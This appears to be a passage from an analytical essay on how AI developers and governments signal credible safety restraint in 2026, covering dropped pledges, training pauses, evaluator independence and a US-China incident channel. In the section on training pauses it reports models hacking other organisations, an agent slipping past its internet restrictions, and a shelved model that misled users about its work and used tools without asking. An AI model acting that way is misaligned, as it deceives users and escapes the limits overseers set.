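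Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company made the change because unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and because the world would be no safer if one company paused while the rest sprinted. Tech Trenches accepted his logic and acknowledged that Anthropic had not hidden the change. Some supporters of such policies had never expected the promises to be ironclad. They hoped companies' voluntary practices would later become a legal minimum.

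The physicist Max Tegmark, a long-standing campaigner for regulation, was less forgiving. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he argued that AI companies had stalled regulation for years and so helped create the race they now used as an excuse. If they had pushed to turn their pledges into law, he said, the race might not have escalated. His argument is compatible with Kaplan's, since a company can be partly to blame for a race and still gain nothing by stopping alone.

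The more likely a sincere developer would have been to drop the pledge, the less Anthropic's withdrawal should damage its reputation. Suppose an observer thought it 60 per cent likely that Anthropic was sincere, meaning that it keeps its promises even when that is hard. If a sincere company had a 20 per cent chance of dropping the pledge, and any other company an 80 per cent chance, the observer's estimate should fall to 27 per cent. But suppose Kaplan is right that the race had made the pledge pointless, so that even a sincere company had a 60 per cent chance of dropping it. Then the estimate should fall only to 53 per cent.

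Patell and Guest describe two ways in which a reputation for restraint makes a promise more credible. An audience may be disposed to believe a sender with a good record, and it may think the sender would hate to lose that record. Anthropic's decision to drop a safety pledge weakened both. Nine months later the company raised $81 billion, which showed that a developer could drop such a pledge and still raise a great deal of money. That makes other developers' promises less believable too, including sincere ones, because audiences have less reason to think that breaking a promise would hurt the developer who made it.

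After February, Anthropic mostly offered to act jointly. In June it called for a coordinated, verifiable way for developers to slow or pause, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a promise the company would never have to keep, because at least one competitor would always refuse. The training delay announced in November is evidence against that view, since Anthropic acted without waiting for anyone else. The delay is also consistent with Kaplan's position, because he had argued against binding promises, not against ever delaying alone. But in the same essay Amodei called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not say what would persuade it.

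### Training pauses and a model OpenAI shelved

In July OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. Both paused some training and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI announced in August that for two weeks it had stopped part of the training that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

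These pauses had a real cost, but a careless developer would probably have paused too, because its software had just attacked strangers and it could expect lawsuits and hearings if that happened again. The Center for American Progress saw the hacking incidents as a possible opening for talks with China, but noted that neither company had instituted a formal pause. When Bessent said in September that America couldn't pause, two of its leading developers had just paused for a few weeks, though he presumably thought of those stoppages as repairs.

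OpenAI halted training of its most powerful models again in September, after an agent found a loophole in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Days later the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes carried on without asking or used outside tools when that was risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off between getting a model to respect its limits and getting it to keep working when a task gets hard.

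Two technology publications emphasised the model's dishonesty. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, reported that the model had failed to meet OpenAI's safety standards, and the writer at Digital Trends said he would rather wait for an honest AI. The decision is hard to see as advertising, because OpenAI had admitted a fault that would put customers off. But an ordinary commercial motive fits well, because a model that lies about its work is a poor product. Digital Trends also noted that OpenAI was facing a Senate hearing that week and a lawsuit from Florida. OpenAI hopes to reuse the underlying model, which would let it recover some of what it spent.

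The table compares these acts with others from 2026. The ratings are the author's judgement, not measurements.

| Act | Cost to the sender | Side benefit | Bundled demand | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pauses after the summer's attacks (both companies) | Medium | Medium: less legal and political trouble | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's September training halt | Medium | Medium: the same | Low | Low |
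| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Medium | Medium: avoids selling a faulty product | Low | Low |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | Medium | Medium: favourable publicity | High: new legislation | Low, though the prospectus supports it |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Unknown | High: fame for a powerful model | Low | High for the model's abilities, low for the cost |
| Amodei's September essay | Low | Medium | High: chip controls and rules for others | Medium: METR reported from inside Anthropic in November |
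| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | High | Medium: new customers | Low | High: its opponent confirmed it |

The refusal to the Pentagon rates best, but it had a nontrivial side benefit. Atlas Daily reports that Anthropic reached the top of Apple's download chart in the days afterward. Someone who thinks those downloads were worth more than the lost military business would rate the refusal much lower. The columns also can't be added up, because even perfect verification of an act that required no sacrifice would prove only that the sender had done something easy.

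### Separating restraint from demands

A developer can make its restraint clearer by announcing it separately from any request that would benefit the developer. In the earlier example, a delay alone did much more to convince a suspicious official that the developer was sincere than a delay announced with a request for a licensing law. In November, Amodei announced a training delay and called for guardrails in the same essay. The title of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, mentions both, and a hurried reader would naturally take the delay as part of the campaign for guardrails.

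Governments can also discuss subjects separately. Before the Trump–Xi dialogue began, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that leaving chip exports for separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two countries later agreed on AI talks, but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes these as part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariffs, so the agreement is poor evidence for Sun's advice.

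Separation has limits, because a sincere developer that fears careless competitors will want a law, and it would be odd to ask it to keep quiet. Audiences may also connect a delay in November with a law the developer requested in March. The developer could keep the demand but remove the parts that serve its own interests. Amodei's November proposal would let states go further than federal law, but the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress would have overridden some state rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says any override should be "surgical". Tech Trenches reports that under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the danger was imminent and involved more than a billion dollars of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Critics had some reason to trust the draft more than the essay, because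 Anthropic had not written the draft for them.

### Choosing acts with few side benefits

An act that brings little publicity or profit should in theory let observers tell sincere developers from insincere ones again, since only the sincere have much reason to do it. Examples include admitting a fault in a model or giving a regulator an unflattering record. Bénabou and Tirole's theory supports this, as do the experiments in which students thought worse of companies that advertised their good works.

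Choosing different dates would probably have done little to protect Anthropic's warnings from suspicion. The blog Tech Trenches complained that each of the company's warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admitted that it could not prove anyone had planned this. Amodei's first essay came ten days before a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, and his second came eleven days after the share listing. But the blog also lists the public prospectus on 26 October and more new models on 9 November. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, all but 4 to 14 October fell within eleven days of at least one of those four events, so an essay published on a random day in that period would probably have looked just as suspicious.

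Developers also can't fully control the side benefits, because journalists decide what to cover. The safest act may be one that brings a lot of attention. A developer should hold back a dangerous model even if doing so makes the developer famous.

### Outside verification and the dispute over METR

Verification makes lying riskier if the evaluator is hard to fool and free to speak. Anthropic let the evaluator METR work there from 12 August to 29 October. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. This supports Amodei's first reason for slowing down, which outsiders had until then had to take largely on trust. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

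Olson reported that sceptics pointed to many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and saw them as a reason for competitors to refuse METR as their evaluator. Ramos asked who would select the evaluators. These objections matter even if METR is honest. Suppose an independent evaluator would approve 95 per cent of careful developers and 20 per cent of careless ones, while a friendly evaluator would approve all careful developers and 80 per cent of careless ones. An observer who was initially 50 per cent confident that a developer was careful should be 83 per cent confident after the independent evaluator's approval, but only 56 per cent confident after the friendly one's. If the observer can't tell which kind of evaluator METR is, their confidence should fall somewhere in between, and Anthropic loses some of the credit it may deserve.

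Amodei's November plan would partly meet this objection by having government agencies, or organisations they license, test models. Olson also reports that some people with ties to Washington were thinking of founding new evaluators. These evaluators would have fewer links to the companies but perhaps less expertise, since many people who understand these models have worked for their makers. As a warning, Olson cites Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions and which he calls largely toothless.

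Evaluators could also check claims that now rest on a company's word. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, except in alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside checks this, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. An evaluator could publish a yes or no on whether the wait had happened, and could confirm that Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November. Neither would reveal a trade secret. Outsiders would still have to infer Anthropic's reasons.

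### Private channels between Washington and Beijing

A private channel helps when a sender would be honest with one audience but has to posture in front of another. Farrell and Gibbons call this problem subversion. An American official can privately admit to his Chinese counterpart that an AI system has escaped control, but the same admission on television might bring calls for his dismissal.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI. In September their governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The wording of the announcement had to suit two publics. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes similar sentences from both governments, but the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese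 government to an "AI" dialogue. Trump had recently adopted the term "Super Intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording.

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the next Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen around 18 November, to advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the Shenzhen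 meeting settled either question.

The channel will also need information from the companies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, consultant Paul Triolo said each government would first have to make its developers report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations allowed, but that talking could still build confidence.

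An alert would be a fairly credible signal, because a government gains little by inventing an embarrassing accident. But it would reassure a rival only about that accident. A country could report every escaped agent promptly and still plan to use AI to dominate its neighbours. Secret talks also do nothing to persuade the public or other companies, who may suspect a deal at their expense. Helen Toner, quoted by the Center for American Progress, thought the United States could influence China greatly by honestly showing what it was observing and how it was responding. The think tank proposed opening the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. Chinese engineers could question such evidence themselves, so they would have less need to trust the Americans' motives.

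### Saying in advance what would end the restraint

A developer that announces a delay without saying what would end it can resume whenever waiting becomes inconvenient and claim that its safety work is done. If it names the conditions beforehand, outsiders can compare them with what happens. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview in April, when it said it planned to block dangerous uses in later models meant for general release. Fable 5 followed that plan in June.

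Anthropic was vaguer about its training delay. It will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI, but the company decides what counts as satisfactory. It could have set a test for its main aim, protecting the model's weights from theft, such as resuming only after outside experts had made ten separate attempts to steal them and failed each time. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of defeating weak security, such security would survive all ten only about 11 per cent of the time. The experts would have to be free to publish a success, and attackers might learn from the test.

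Alignment is much harder to test this way because there is no agreed measure of it. A developer could also set conditions it knows it will meet, or withdraw them later, as Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February. The conditions can also turn out to be wrong, and a developer that discovered a new danger would have to keep waiting even after meeting them all.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposed a signal that would require a much greater sacrifice and set conditions for ending it. He and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing to superintelligence regardless, and then only as fast as needed to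 avoid losing to China. A government that only wanted to look careful would be unlikely to go that far. But Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so China could catch up by prolonging the talks. American officials would also have to judge China's intentions, and they could end the pause because they mistook a cautious Chinese government for one determined to race.
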